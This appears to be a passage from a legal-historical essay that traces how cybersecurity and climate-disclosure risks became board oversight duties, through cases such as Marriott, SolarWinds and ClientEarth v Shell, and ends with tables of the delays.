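In November 1988 a graduate student released a program, later called the Morris worm, that disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. The next year a group of large companies formed the European Security Forum to share knowledge about protecting their systems. The table measures delays from 1989, which is a cautious choice because companies had restricted access to their mainframes since the 1970s. A possible American starting point is 1999, when financial companies set up a center for exchanging warnings about attacks. Using that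 date would shorten every delay in the table by ten years.

Congress made hacking a crime in the 1980s, but that law put no duties on the companies that hackers attacked. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 required regulators to set standards for protecting customers' records. The bank agencies issued theirs in February 2001, in a document that also repealed their Year 2000 guidelines. Every bank needed a written information security program. The board or a board committee had to approve and oversee the program, and managers had to report on it at least once a year.

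The 2001 guidelines applied only to banks and covered only customer information. Other companies mostly faced laws about what to do after a breach. California passed the first in 2002, requiring companies to tell residents when someone had stolen their data, and every other state eventually followed. These laws made breaches public, so shareholders could find out about them and sue, but they did not require good security.

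The United States still has no general law on how well a company must protect its systems, as the law professor Jennifer Arlen points out in *Directors’ Caremark Liability for Fraudulent Disclosures to Customers about the Company’s Cybersecurity* (2025). Some states and industries have their own rules. New York, for example, requires businesses that hold its residents' private information to maintain "reasonable safeguards".

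### What regulators asked of other boards

In October 2011 the SEC's staff explained how existing disclosure rules applied to cybersecurity but gave boards no particular role. In February 2018 the commissioners themselves issued guidance, in which they said a company's disclosure controls would work best if its directors knew about the cyber risks and incidents it had faced.

New York's financial regulator went further in 2017. Its rules require the banks, insurers and other financial companies it licenses to have specific protections such as encryption. Each company must have a chief information security officer who reports to the board in writing at least once a year. Amendments in 2023 required boards to understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee it.

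The SEC adopted a cybersecurity disclosure rule for public companies in July 2023. Annual reports must now describe how the board oversees cyber risk and name any committee responsible. A company must also report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. In principle, a board that does not oversee cyber risk could comply by disclosing that fact, but few boards would want to disclose it.

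The European Union regulates boards more directly. Article 20 of its NIS2 directive, adopted in December 2022, applies to companies in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. Their management bodies must approve the company's cybersecurity measures, oversee how managers carry them out, and take training. Member states must make it possible to hold those bodies liable for violations. The states had until October 2024 to write this into national law, and many were late. A director's personal risk depends on how each country wrote its law.

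Most boards outside finance had taken up cybersecurity before any of these rules required it. In a 2015 survey of large companies around the world by the Georgia Institute of Technology, 63% of respondents said their boards were actively addressing computer and information security, up from 33% in 2012. "Addressing" a risk is vaguer than assigning it to someone, so 2015 may be a little early for the common practice milestone. The accounting firm EY used a stricter measure and found that 74% of the hundred largest American companies said in their 2018 filings that a board committee oversaw cybersecurity, rising to 87% in 2020. Hackers stole data from Target, Home Depot and Sony between the two Georgia Tech surveys, and those thefts probably influenced more directors than the SEC's staff did.

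### The first breach suits

Hackers stole at least 45 million card numbers from TJX, which owns T.J. Maxx, in the mid-2000s. Shareholders brought a derivative suit in Delaware in 2010 but settled it without a ruling on whether the board's oversight duty covered hacking.

Courts dismissed the next three suits, each for a different reason. Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's network three times between 2008 and 2010. A shareholder asked the board to sue over the breaches, the board refused, and the shareholder sued in 2014. Asking first is usually a mistake, because the shareholder then has to show that the refusal was improper. Wyndham's board had discussed the attacks at 14 meetings, and a federal judge in New Jersey dismissed the suit that October.

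Target's directors faced suits from early 2014 over the theft of 40 million customers' card details. The company appointed a special committee, which investigated for almost two years and concluded that suing the directors would not be in Target's interests. A judge dismissed the case in July 2016. Allied Chemical's directors had tried much the same defense in the 1970s.

A federal judge in Atlanta dismissed the Home Depot suit on November 30, 2016. The suit arose from the theft of card data from the chain's checkout terminals, according to *A Failed Strategy* (Dissent, 2016), a post by the pseudonymous editor of a data-breach site. This judge did consider oversight, and found that Home Depot had a reporting system because its audit committee had received regular reports on data security and its board had received briefings. The judge also found that fixing known weaknesses too slowly was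 not bad faith. While the shareholders were appealing, Home Depot settled without paying damages. It promised governance changes and agreed to pay up to about $1.1 million of the shareholders' legal fees.

In January 2019 a California judge approved a $29 million settlement of derivative claims over data breaches at Yahoo, of which roughly $11 million went to the lawyers. Hackers had stolen data on all three billion of Yahoo's accounts in 2013 and on 500 million in a separate attack in 2014. Yahoo disclosed neither until 2016, after it had agreed to sell its main business to Verizon, which then cut the price by $350 million. The settlement is weak evidence of what an ordinary oversight claim is worth, because the shareholders had accused Yahoo's leaders of knowing about a hack and hiding it, which is more serious than failing to watch for one.

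### Marriott's well-informed board

Marriott bought a rival hotel group, Starwood, for $13 billion in September 2016. Two years later it discovered that hackers had been inside Starwood's reservation database since July 2014, exposing the personal information of up to 500 million guests. A pension fund for St. Louis firefighters obtained about 3,000 pages of company records and sued in December 2019.

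The fund first challenged Marriott's purchase of Starwood. Marriott's board had ranked cybersecurity as the company's top risk for 2016, yet it ordered no specific check of Starwood's security before the purchase. That may have been the board's worst lapse, but no court has ruled on it. In *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2021) held that this part of the suit came too late, because the fund sued about ten weeks after the three-year limit, which ran from the deal's closing. The fund had asked for Marriott's records within the three years, but Will held that this request did not pause the time limit.

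The records helped the directors' case for the period after the purchase. In February 2017 the chief information officer told them that Starwood did not require its hotels to follow the card industry's security standards or to replace sensitive data with stand-in codes, a technique called tokenization. Managers promised to start on tokenization at once, and auditors and consultants hired by Marriott were also examining Starwood's systems. The full board's next update came a year later. Will thought the work had probably been too slow, but still saw it as an attempt to fix the problems.

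The fund also had to show that Marriott had broken a law and that the directors knew it. The card standards did not count as law, because card companies impose them by contract. The FTC expects reasonable security, but the fund had no facts showing that the directors knew Marriott's fell short. Britain's data regulator had fined Marriott £18.4 million under the GDPR over the hack, but Will saw nothing to suggest that the board had knowingly let the company violate the GDPR.

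Finally, the fund argued that Marriott had broken state laws by taking too long to tell its guests about the breach. The board heard about malware in the system on September 18, 2018. But Marriott did not learn until November 19 that the hackers might have accessed personal information, and it announced the breach 11 days later.

Will dismissed the suit but described cybersecurity as "a central compliance risk deserving of board level monitoring" and wrote that corporate governance must evolve along with cybersecurity law. Her opinion is the best marker of when courts recognized cybersecurity as a board duty. The date could also be put at 2016, when the judge in the Home Depot case applied the oversight duty to data security without considering whether it extended that far.

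### SolarWinds and the silent board

SolarWinds sold software that companies and government agencies used to manage their networks. Its main product, Orion, needed access to customers' systems. Russian hackers hid malicious code in Orion's updates, and by the company's count the attack affected up to 18,000 customers. After SolarWinds disclosed the attack in December 2020, its shares lost almost 40% of their value.

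SolarWinds' directors had much less evidence of oversight than Marriott's. According to the complaint, the full board did not discuss cybersecurity between October 2018, when the company went public, and the discovery of the attack 26 months later. It had left the subject to its nominating and governance committee and its audit committee. The nominating and governance committee heard a briefing in February 2019 and added cybersecurity to its charter that April. It planned another discussion, probably for January 2020, that never happened. The shareholders alleged that the audit committee had never discussed the subject. SolarWinds later produced minutes of an April 2020 discussion, which it should have handed over before the shareholders sued. The company had been using the password "solarwinds123" since at least 2017, and an outsider had warned its technology staff about this in November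 2019.

In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund, et al. v. Mike Bingle, et al* (2022), Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock called cybersecurity "mission critical" for online service providers. He still dismissed the claim, for three reasons:

- The shareholders had not credibly alleged that the directors let SolarWinds break the law. The SEC's 2018 guidance was about disclosure, and a cybersecurity guide from the New York Stock Exchange was not binding.
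- The company had at least a minimal system for reporting risks, including this one, because two working committees were responsible for it.
- The directors had not ignored any warning serious enough to imply bad faith. Glasscock regarded the 2019 briefing as an example of oversight, and nobody had told the board or its committees about the password.

The second reason is hard to reconcile with *Marchand*, where the court inferred bad faith from how little Blue Bell's board had discussed listeria. SolarWinds' full board had apparently discussed hacking even less. The difference is that Blue Bell had no committee for food safety, while SolarWinds had two for cybersecurity, and one of them had met about it. Glasscock thought a prudent director would have been concerned to hear nothing from the committees for 26 months. But he classed the failure to ask as carelessness, and SolarWinds' charter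 excused its directors from paying damages for carelessness. He also made some allowance for the pandemic and the company having recently gone public. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in 2023.

On this reasoning, a single briefing may be enough to defeat the claim that a board had no system at all, at least where no law requires more. Glasscock read *Marchand* as requiring proof that the directors acted in bad faith, not just proof that controls were missing, and he thought this requirement mattered more for risks that no statute covers.

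He also left open whether the oversight duty covers business risks at all, and whether a crime by outsiders can be connected closely enough to a board's inaction to make its members liable. SolarWinds only partly fits the idea that a risk becomes part of the duty once a law covers it. The judge was willing to call cybersecurity mission critical even though the shareholders could not identify a law the company had broken, but that gap was also the first reason they lost.

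### Suing over the lie instead of the hack

Arlen argues that SolarWinds' shareholders should have sued over lies to customers about the company's security, which are illegal, rather than over weak security itself, which is usually legal in the United States. From late 2017, a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website described strong password practices and secure software development. The company also claimed to follow a framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. According to the SEC's allegations, which Arlen relies on, the company's own reviews contradicted this. A 2017 review found it deficient in three of the framework's five core areas. In 2019 it could show that it met only 6% of 325 controls in a federal security program.

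On Arlen's theory, a claim of this kind requires four things. The company must have unlawfully misled its customers about its security. The deception must have threatened the business itself, because customers would leave if they learned of it. The directors must have knowingly neglected to oversee what the company told customers. Finally, the false statements must have caused the losses the shareholders are suing over.

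The theory's main advantage is that it makes causation easier to prove. A board that learns its security is weak may lawfully decide that better protection is not worth the cost, so shareholders cannot easily show that a more attentive board would have prevented the hack. But a board that learns of an illegal false statement has to stop it, so shareholders need to show only that proper oversight would have uncovered it.

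The drawback is that they can usually recover only the losses caused by the lie, such as legal expenses and the business of customers who left because the company had deceived them. They could recover the cost of the hack itself only in rare cases, such as if the weaknesses were so bad that no board could in good faith have told customers about them and left them unfixed.

Arlen contrasts the two companies as evidence that the deception caused the damage. Marriott's share price recovered quickly, while SolarWinds' license revenue fell by more than a quarter, and in January 2025 its shares were 65% below their level of five years earlier. The contrast is not very persuasive, because SolarWinds' own product had carried the hackers into its customers' networks. That would have frightened customers away even if the Security Statement had been entirely true.

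Arlen also has little direct evidence of what the directors did, and she acknowledges that the record does not settle the question. She infers that the gap between the company's statements and its practices was too wide for an attentive board to miss, so the directors either never asked managers to compare the two or knew about the gap and did nothing. She thinks it unlikely that managers deceived them, partly because some directors had known the company since before it went public. But Glasscock had already treated one failure to ask as mere carelessness. Shareholders using Arlen's theory would have to persuade a judge that the directors knew it was their job to check the Security Statement.

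### What happened to the SEC's case

The SEC had sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023, partly over the same Security Statement. In July 2024, federal judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case but let the SEC pursue its claims about passwords and access controls. He found that the SEC had adequately alleged that parts of the statement were false, which supported the first step of Arlen's argument.

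Later evidence was better for SolarWinds. Tannenbaum and Rudawski report in *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025) that the SEC acknowledged, in a joint statement of undisputed facts, that the company had implemented practices described in the Security Statement. These included using the NIST framework, enforcing complex passwords and testing its software for vulnerabilities. SolarWinds asked for judgment without a trial, arguing that the SEC "all but concedes the point", according to MLex's *SolarWinds moves for judgment against US SEC claims over cyberattack* (2025).

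The SEC opposed the motion, so it did not think it had conceded that much. A company can have a password policy and enforce it on most systems while leaving the password "solarwinds123" on one of them. The two sides announced a settlement in July 2025, before the judge ruled. In November the SEC dropped the case permanently without any penalty, so no court decided whether the Security Statement was false.

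We can learn less from the SEC's decision to drop the case than from the admissions. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the decision as an exercise of discretion that does not necessarily reflect the agency's view of any other case. The agency's priorities had also changed under a new administration. And it needed to show that the Security Statement had deceived investors. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* points out that SolarWinds had published the statement for customers, nearly a year before it sold shares to the public. Shareholders suing on Arlen's theory would not have had this problem, because they would be arguing that the company had deceived its customers.

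The collapse of the SEC's case therefore doesn't refute Arlen's legal argument, but SolarWinds now looks like a poor example of it. She wrote that the shareholders "likely would have prevailed" with a claim about false statements. In 2022 a judge would have had to accept their specific allegations about those statements as true, so they might have defeated a motion to dismiss if they had also found something connecting the directors to the statements. Given what the SEC acknowledged in 2025, it is hard to see how they would have won at trial.

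### The oversight claims that did survive

In March 2025, The D&O Diary's *Cybersecurity and the Duty of Oversight* (2025) called the record of cybersecurity claims "less than promising". No surviving claim has come to light since then, but one could have gone unnoticed because Delaware judges sometimes rule by telephone, as Laster did in the Facebook privacy case.

Judges are still willing to let oversight claims proceed. In September 2025, a Delaware court allowed one against former directors and officers of the drug company Teligent over compliance with federal drug rules (Bonadurer, *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*). Chancellor McCormick allowed most of a suit over $191 million that the bank Regions had paid because of unlawful overdraft fees (Stanisci, *Delaware Court of Chancery Sustains Caremark Claims in Shareholder Derivative Action*).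 She also let claims proceed against directors and officers of eXp World Holdings over their response to signs of sexual misconduct (law firm Akin, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support*...).

In all three cases the alleged wrongdoing was the company's own or took place in its workplace. Will had noted that Marriott, by contrast, was "the victim of an illegal act rather than the perpetrator". Shareholders of a hacked company must also show that the company itself broke the law and that the directors knew about it. They could point to false statements to customers. They may also be able to point to violations of New York's 2023 amendments or the national laws implementing NIS2, since a board that never looked at its company's security could itself be breaking those rules. Such a board could no longer argue, as SolarWinds' directors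 did, that no law required it to do more.

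## Did climate disclosure become a board duty?

Climate disclosure became a board duty for the largest companies in Britain, the European Union and Australia. In the United States, the SEC adopted a rule in 2024 that would have made public companies describe how their boards oversee climate risk. The rule never took effect, and in 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind it. No Delaware judge is known to have ruled on whether directors' oversight duty covers climate risk.

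People often confuse three duties. A duty to disclose means telling investors how climate change, or the policies meant to limit it, could affect the company. A duty to oversee means the directors must keep track of those effects themselves. A duty to cut emissions is separate from both. An oil company could meet the first two by having its board study the risk carefully, decide to drill more and tell investors so. A Dutch court ordered Shell in 2021 to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030, but the order bound the company, not its directors, and an appeals court overturned it in November 2024.

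The table dates the first two duties separately, with the number of years after 1998 in parentheses.

| Milestone | Disclosing climate risk | Overseeing climate risk |
|---|---|---|
| Management concern | 1998 at the latest (0) | 1998 at the latest (0) |
| Binding law | 2013: Britain required listed companies to report emissions (15) | 2003: the EU required power stations and factories to hold permits for their emissions (5) |
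| Board named | 2013: the British figures had to appear in the directors' own report (15) | 2019: the Bank of England told the boards of banks and insurers to oversee the risk (21) |
| Common practice | Probably about 2022; the year is an estimate (about 24) | Probably about 2022; the year is an estimate (about 24) |
| First suit | 2019 at the latest: shareholders sued Exxon's directors over statements about climate costs (21) | 2023: ClientEarth sued Shell's directors (25) |
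| Judicial recognition | None known (at least 28) | None known in Delaware (at least 28); arguably 2023 in England (25) |
| Surviving claim | None known (at least 28) | None known (at least 28) |

In 1998 BP, Boeing, American Electric Power and others joined a business council on climate change, whose members agreed to look for ways to reduce their emissions. The starting date could also be 1989, when oil, coal and car companies formed the Global Climate Coalition to fight limits on emissions, because lobbying is one way to manage the risk of regulation. That would add nine years to every delay measured from 1998.

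### From questionnaires to a federal rule

Investors asked companies about climate change before regulators did. In 2002, 35 institutional investors sent a questionnaire on the subject to the world's 500 largest companies through a new organization called the Carbon Disclosure Project. Nearly half answered. Companies faced no penalty for not answering, and could choose what to reveal if they did.

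In February 2010, the SEC issued guidance explaining when existing rules required companies to discuss climate change. The guidance created no new duty. A company might have to disclose the cost of a new emissions law, a fall in demand for its products, or the threat of storms and floods to its buildings. As with pollution in the 1970s, the test was whether the effect on the company was material to investors.

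In a 2015 speech to the insurance market Lloyd's of London, Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, described three kinds of financial risk from climate change: physical damage, the transition to cleaner energy, and lawsuits. That December the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). Its final recommendations, in June 2017, listed eleven things companies should disclose, including how the board oversees climate-related risks and opportunities.

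The recommendations were voluntary, and a company could follow the one on board oversight by admitting that its board did nothing. Few companies would want to publish that, so the recommendation also put pressure on boards to assign the subject to somebody. Britain required its largest companies to report along TCFD lines from 2022, and by then many large American companies were doing so voluntarily. The common practice estimate is based on this reporting, so it measures what companies wrote about their boards, which may differ from what the directors discussed.

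In March 2024 the SEC adopted a climate disclosure rule by three votes to two. It would have required companies to describe the board's oversight of climate risk, name any committee responsible, and disclose material climate risks and some of the costs of severe weather. Larger companies would also have had to report their own emissions if these were material. The SEC had dropped a proposal to make companies say whether any director had expertise in climate risk.

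### How the SEC abandoned its rule

States and business groups sued immediately, and the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took the combined case. In April 2024 the SEC suspended the rule while the case was pending. In March 2025, after a change of president, it voted to stop defending the rule, as Deloitte's *SEC Releases Status Report on Final Rule on Climate-Related Disclosures* (2025) recounts. That July it told the court it had no plans to reconsider the rule and asked the judges to decide the case.

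The court declined to rule. Its September order, described in DLA Piper's *Eighth Circuit pauses SEC climate rules litigation pending SEC action* (2025), paused the case until the SEC either reconsidered the rule through the usual public process or defended it. The SEC probably wanted a ruling because, if the judges had held that it lacked the power to adopt such a rule, later commissioners could not easily have brought the rule back.

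In May 2026 the SEC sent the White House office that reviews regulations a proposal to rescind the rule, and told the court that it would not resume defending it, according to Ballotpedia's *SEC moves to rescind 2024 climate disclosure rule* (2026). Public pension managers objected that the rule would give investors information they could not always get elsewhere, as Chemnick (2026) reported in *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*. The comment period closed on August 3. A week later, OneStop ESG's *SEC Climate Rule Status Update* (2026) noted that no court had ruled on whether the rule was lawful. A court may still have to, because investor advocates have questioned whether the reversal is legal, according to Law360's *SEC Climate Rule Reversal May Spark Fresh Lawsuit*.

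The SEC is also making it harder for investors to press companies directly. *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* (Attanayake, 2026) describes an October 2026 move against shareholder proposals on climate. Such proposals do not bind a company even if they win a vote, but managers often feel some pressure to respond.

### The laws that remain

California passed two disclosure laws in October 2023. SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their emissions. The first reports were due in August 2026, days after the SEC's comment period closed (Duman, 2026, *SEC Climate Disclosure Rule Heads for Rescission as California's Reporting Deadline Arrives*). SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report on climate risk along TCFD lines, including the board's oversight. In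 November 2025 a federal appeals court blocked enforcement of SB 261 while business groups challenged it, so the law that went ahead requires emissions figures but no report on board oversight.

The EU adopted its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive in December 2022. It was to cover about 50,000 companies and requires those covered to report, among other things, what role their governing bodies play in sustainability. In early 2026, after complaints about the cost, the EU limited the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover, which exempted well over four fifths of them. The EU also dropped a requirement in a related law that large companies adopt plans for cutting their emissions.

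Australia has gone in the other direction. A 2024 statute requires climate reports from its largest companies for financial years starting in 2025, and from groups of smaller companies in 2026 and 2027. The reports must describe the board's oversight, and the directors must sign a declaration, which in the first years says that the company took reasonable steps to comply. For now, only the regulator can bring most kinds of suit over the more speculative contents, such as forecasts of how the company would fare in a warmer world.

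### What the Hutley opinions argued

Long before that statute, two Australian barristers, Noel Hutley and Sebastian Hartford-Davis, argued that directors already had to consider climate risk. They made the argument in a 2016 opinion for the Centre for Policy Development, a think tank, on instructions from the law firm MinterEllison. They relied on the Australian duty of care, which directors can breach without acting in bad faith.

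According to the Centre for Policy Development's *2016 Hutley Opinion on directors duties and climate change*, the barristers reasoned that a court would regard many climate risks as foreseeable, and that a careful director would consider any foreseeable risk that could harm the company. A director who did not might therefore be liable, even though no statute mentioned the climate. The barristers also reassured directors who feared that considering the climate might itself breach their duties to shareholders. They thought it was "likely to be only a matter of time" before somebody sued.

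A barrister's opinion is advice to a client and is not binding. Allens' *A high risk jurisdiction climate change and directors duties* (May 2020) noted that no Australian court had considered the question. But the opinion got the attention of people who could act without a court ruling. It was launched to more than 30 business leaders, fund managers, lawyers and regulators, and a few months later an official at Australia's bank and insurance regulator cited it in a speech urging companies to treat climate change as a financial risk.

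The barristers updated their opinion twice. According to MinterEllison's *Summary of updated Hutley opinion 2019* (2019), they found in 2019 that changing views of climate risk among regulators, companies and the public had raised the standard that a reasonable director had to meet. By 2021 they thought market expectations had raised it considerably further. They also warned of liability for "greenwashing", when a company's claims about the climate do not match its conduct (Barker, *New Hutley Opinion*, 2021). In *Climate Change and Directors’ Duties*, English barristers at Essex Court Chambers cite the 2021 opinion's view that the TCFD's recommendations had become an industry standard, and expect English law to go the same way.

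The opinions helped to bring about the change they described. The first encouraged regulators to take climate risk seriously, and the later ones cited the regulators' views as evidence that the standard had risen. This reasoning is circular but not mistaken, because what counts as reasonable care depends partly on what informed people expect. The opinions' sponsors also had an interest in a strong conclusion, since MinterEllison advises boards on climate risk. Ten years after the first opinion, no Australian court is known to have held a director liable for ignoring climate risk, so the opinions influenced regulators and boards much more than judges.

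### Why ClientEarth lost

The best test of the argument so far was in England, where directors also owe a duty of reasonable care. In 2023 ClientEarth, an environmental law charity that held 27 shares in Shell, tried to bring a derivative claim against the company's eleven directors. The *Law Gazette* called it the first such claim under the Companies Act 2006 about a company's environmental strategy.

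Shell had set a target of net zero emissions by 2050, but ClientEarth argued that the directors had no credible plan for meeting it. Most of an oil company's emissions come from customers burning its products (Scope 3 emissions). Shell had no target for reducing the total of these emissions before 2050, only a target for emissions per unit of energy sold, which it could meet while its total emissions grew. ClientEarth also pointed to 27 large oil and gas projects under construction, which it said held 2.48 billion barrels.

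An English shareholder needs the court's permission to continue a derivative claim, and must first show a case strong enough to succeed if nobody answered it. Trower (2023), in *ClientEarth v Shell Plc*, accepted that climate change posed material and foreseeable risks to Shell, which the company did not dispute in broad terms. He refused permission because of how ClientEarth attacked the directors' response:

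- The duty to promote the company's success depends on what directors honestly believe. An unreasonable belief is not a breach if it is honest.
- The duty of care allows any decision within the range open to a reasonable board. ClientEarth's main witness was one of its own lawyers, who had no expertise in climate science or oil prices, and its evidence did not explain how the directors had gone wrong in weighing climate risk against everything else.
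- An order to adopt a lawful climate strategy would be too vague to enforce. A bare declaration that the directors were in breach would serve no purpose.
- A charity with 27 shares was probably pursuing its own policy agenda, so the claim was not in good faith.

ClientEarth also had little support from Shell's other shareholders. More than 88% of votes backed Shell's strategy in 2021, and 80% backed a progress report on it a year later. The investors who wrote in support of the claim and disclosed their holdings together owned about 0.17% of the shares.

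Robert Carnwath, a retired judge of Britain's Supreme Court, found none of this persuasive. Writing in *ClientEarth v Shell*, Carnwath (2024) argued that the directors had already weighed the competing considerations when they adopted the 2050 target, and that the judgment never answered whether they had any credible way of reaching it. He added that a lawyer's statement would have been normal evidence in a case against a local council, and that a declaration would have forced the board to act. He also worried about the order that ClientEarth pay Shell's costs, which departed from the usual practice at that stage. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in November 2023.

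Carnwath is right that the judgment contains little about whether Shell's plan could work. But he assumes that adopting a target commits the directors to it. Directors can change their minds about a commercial goal, and Trower thought they had to keep an open mind. If a board became liable for missing a voluntary target, other boards would have a good reason not to set one.

Sales (2025), a sitting Supreme Court judge, thinks in *Directors' duties and climate change* that challenges to a board's procedure are more likely to succeed than challenges to its strategy. English courts normally ask only what a director honestly believed, but they apply an objective test to a director who never considered the company's interests or unreasonably overlooked a very important one. A board that ignored the flood risk to a particular factory would therefore be easier to challenge than Shell's, which had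 published a strategy. In Delaware, a record of having discussed the risk at issue also helped Duke Energy's directors.

The Shell case may count as judicial recognition, depending on how far English law can substitute for Delaware law. Trower treated responding to climate risk as an ordinary part of the directors' job, subject to their ordinary duties, and rejected ClientEarth's attempt to create a special climate duty.

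### Oversight duty or business risk?

The fullest argument that Delaware's oversight duty covers climate risk comes from Cynthia Williams, a law professor at Indiana University. She wrote a 2021 report with Alex Cooper and Sarah Barker, the MinterEllison lawyer who had instructed Hutley. Leo Strine, who wrote *Marchand*, commented on the report before publication. Williams revisits the argument in *Climate Change and Corporate Law in the United States* (2025) and finds it stronger than before.

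The argument for a board duty starts from financial risk. Droughts, storms and changes in energy policy can cost a company a great deal, and directors who deliberately ignore a serious financial risk are not acting in good faith. Under *Marchand*, the duty of oversight covers operations and finances, so where climate risk is mission-critical, the board needs a system for monitoring it. Williams says only that directors must consider the risk, and they may then decide to change nothing.

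The main objection is that climate risk is business risk, like the mortgage losses in *Citigroup*. The law professor Stephen Bainbridge goes further. He calls *Caremark* itself a mistake and argues that courts should not compound it by extending the duty to environmental and social matters, where directors would have to balance the interests of many groups. Roy Shapira, who has studied the cases since *Marchand*, is more sympathetic to broad oversight. But he finds that claims about pure business risk survive only where the public could suffer great harm or the company's reputation could collapse, and he does not think climate risk has reached that point.

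Williams has a good answer to Bainbridge, because a board can study a threat to its own company's profits without balancing anyone else's interests. Her answer to *Citigroup* is weaker. Two of her main examples of courts reviewing how boards oversee business risk are Facebook and Boeing, but Facebook had a consent order to obey, and aircraft safety is heavily regulated. Her closest climate example is a group of suits against the leaders of PG&E, a California utility whose power lines started wildfires. Those suits were brought under California law, ended in settlements, and concerned equipment maintenance at least as much as the climate.

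The argument is much stronger where a company has misled people. Williams expects the first successful climate claim to involve false statements, perhaps about a company's progress towards net zero. Lying to investors is illegal whether or not the SEC has a climate rule, so directors could not defend it as a business decision. Causation is also easier to prove than in a claim over physical harm from climate change. If a fruit grower failed because its pollinating bees had died, for example, shareholders would have to show that climate change, rather than disease, killed them. Arlen makes much the same case for suing over false statements about cybersecurity. Neither theory has yet won in Delaware, and Williams acknowledges that no published Delaware opinion has discussed hers.

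### Directors in three countries

Andrew Winden, in the *Hastings Law Journal*, finds that directors worry more about climate change where carelessness is enough for liability, as one would expect if the law affects their concern. In surveys, American directors did not regard climate change as an important subject for their boards. Australian and Canadian directors ranked it among the top challenges for their companies and among the top two priorities for their governments.

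Winden suggests that the difference in liability may explain the difference in attitude. Directors in Australia and Canada can be liable for negligence in monitoring a risk, and prominent lawyers have specifically warned them about climate risk. In Delaware, the claims that survived involved breaches of law or accounting failures, so prominent lawyers concluded that directors had no duty to monitor other business risks. Winden proposes that Delaware's courts confirm that the duty of oversight covers existing laws on climate risk, and then either extend that duty to business risks or treat it as part of the duty of care again, as Allen did.

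The comparison is suggestive but covers only three countries, which differ in many other ways. Climate change is more partisan in the United States, and survey answers partly reflect what is respectable to say. Canada had a national carbon price, and Australia has had severe bushfires. The Shell case shows that a negligence standard gives shareholders little practical help against a board that has a strategy. If liability explains the survey results, it probably does so through lawyers' advice to directors, since no court in either country is known to have made directors pay.

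### When recognition goes backwards

In October 2023 the U.S. federal bank regulators told the boards of banks with more than $100 billion in assets to understand and oversee climate risk. They withdrew that guidance two years later, even though the risk remained. There was no similar reversal for the other four risks; bank regulators repealed their Year 2000 guidelines, but only after the danger had passed.

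This creates a problem for the milestones, which record only when something first happened. Federal regulators named the boards of large American banks in an instruction in 2023, and that date still counts even though the instruction is no longer in effect. A Kaplan-Meier estimate has the same problem, because a case leaves the count once it reaches the milestone and cannot return. The simplest fix is to record both when a risk first reached each milestone and whether the duty still exists. Climate disclosure did become a duty in several places, but what federal law requires of American directors today differs from what the SEC adopted in 2024.

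Some forms of legal recognition are easier to undo than others. Three SEC commissioners adopted the climate rule, and a different majority could start to remove it. Repealing Australia's reporting duty would take an act of parliament. But legislation can also be cut back quickly, as when EU lawmakers removed most companies from their directive within four years of adopting it. Court rulings may last longer because judges generally follow precedent, but no Delaware ruling has established a board duty on climate risk.

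The reversal may also delay such a ruling, because a company cannot violate a rule that never took effect, and that makes bad faith harder to plead. Large companies that operate in Europe or Australia will still have reporting duties there, and their boards will probably keep receiving climate reports. A company that does business only in, say, Texas has few disclosure duties beyond the general one to tell investors about material risks, which it already had before 2010.

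## How long did the five risks take?

Regulators made boards responsible for these risks a median of 12 years after large companies began managing them. Most exposed companies had assigned oversight of the risk to their boards after a median of 24 years, and courts recognized it as part of the oversight duty after a median of 32. A shareholder claim over privacy has survived in court, and arguably one over pollution has too, but none has over the other three risks.

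| Milestone | Pollution | Year 2000 | Privacy | Cybersecurity | Climate disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management concern | 1971* | 1995* | 1998* | 1989* | 1998* |
| Binding law | 1970 | 1998 | 1999 | 2001 | 2013 |
| Board named | 1979* | 1997 | 2019* | 2001 | 2013 |
| Common practice | 1996* | 1998* | 2020* | 2015* | 2022* |
| First suit | 1977* | None known | 2018* | 2010* | 2019* |
| Judicial recognition | 1996* | Never | 2019* | 2021* | Open |
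| Surviving claim | 2020* | Never | 2023 | Open | Open |

An asterisk marks an estimate, a latest possible year, or a date that could reasonably be placed in another year. "Open" means that the event had not happened by December 2026, and "never" means that the danger passed first. The pollution date for common practice is the middle of a range from 1991 to 2001.

The 2020 pollution claim needs the biggest caveat because Plains All American was a limited partnership whose partnership agreement replaced fiduciary duties with contractual ones. The judge had therefore dismissed the fiduciary claims a year earlier. Montgomery-Reeves (2020), in *Inter-Marketing Group USA, Inc. v. Gregory L. Armstrong, et al*, allowed only a claim that the general partner, itself a company, had broken the agreement by failing to oversee its pipelines. She dismissed every claim against the individual directors.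 The table still includes 2020 because the allegations were about poor oversight, but on a strict reading, no fiduciary claim over pollution has survived.

### Years from management concern

| Endpoint | Pollution | Year 2000 | Privacy | Cybersecurity | Climate disclosure | Median | Range so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board named | 8 | 2 | 21 | 12 | 15 | 12 | 2 to 21 |
| Common practice | 25 | 3 | 22 | 26 | 24 | 24 | 3 to 26 |
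| Judicial recognition | 25 | Never | 21 | 32 | 28+ | 32 | 21 to 32 |
| Surviving claim | 49 | Never | 25 | 37+ | 28+ | 49 | 25 to 49 |

The median delay for naming the board was 12 years (the five delays were 2, 8, 12, 15 and 21 years). For common practice, the median was 24 years (3, 22, 24, 25 and 26). Four of those five delays are within four years of each other, but that may be chance, because every end date in the common-practice row is an estimate.

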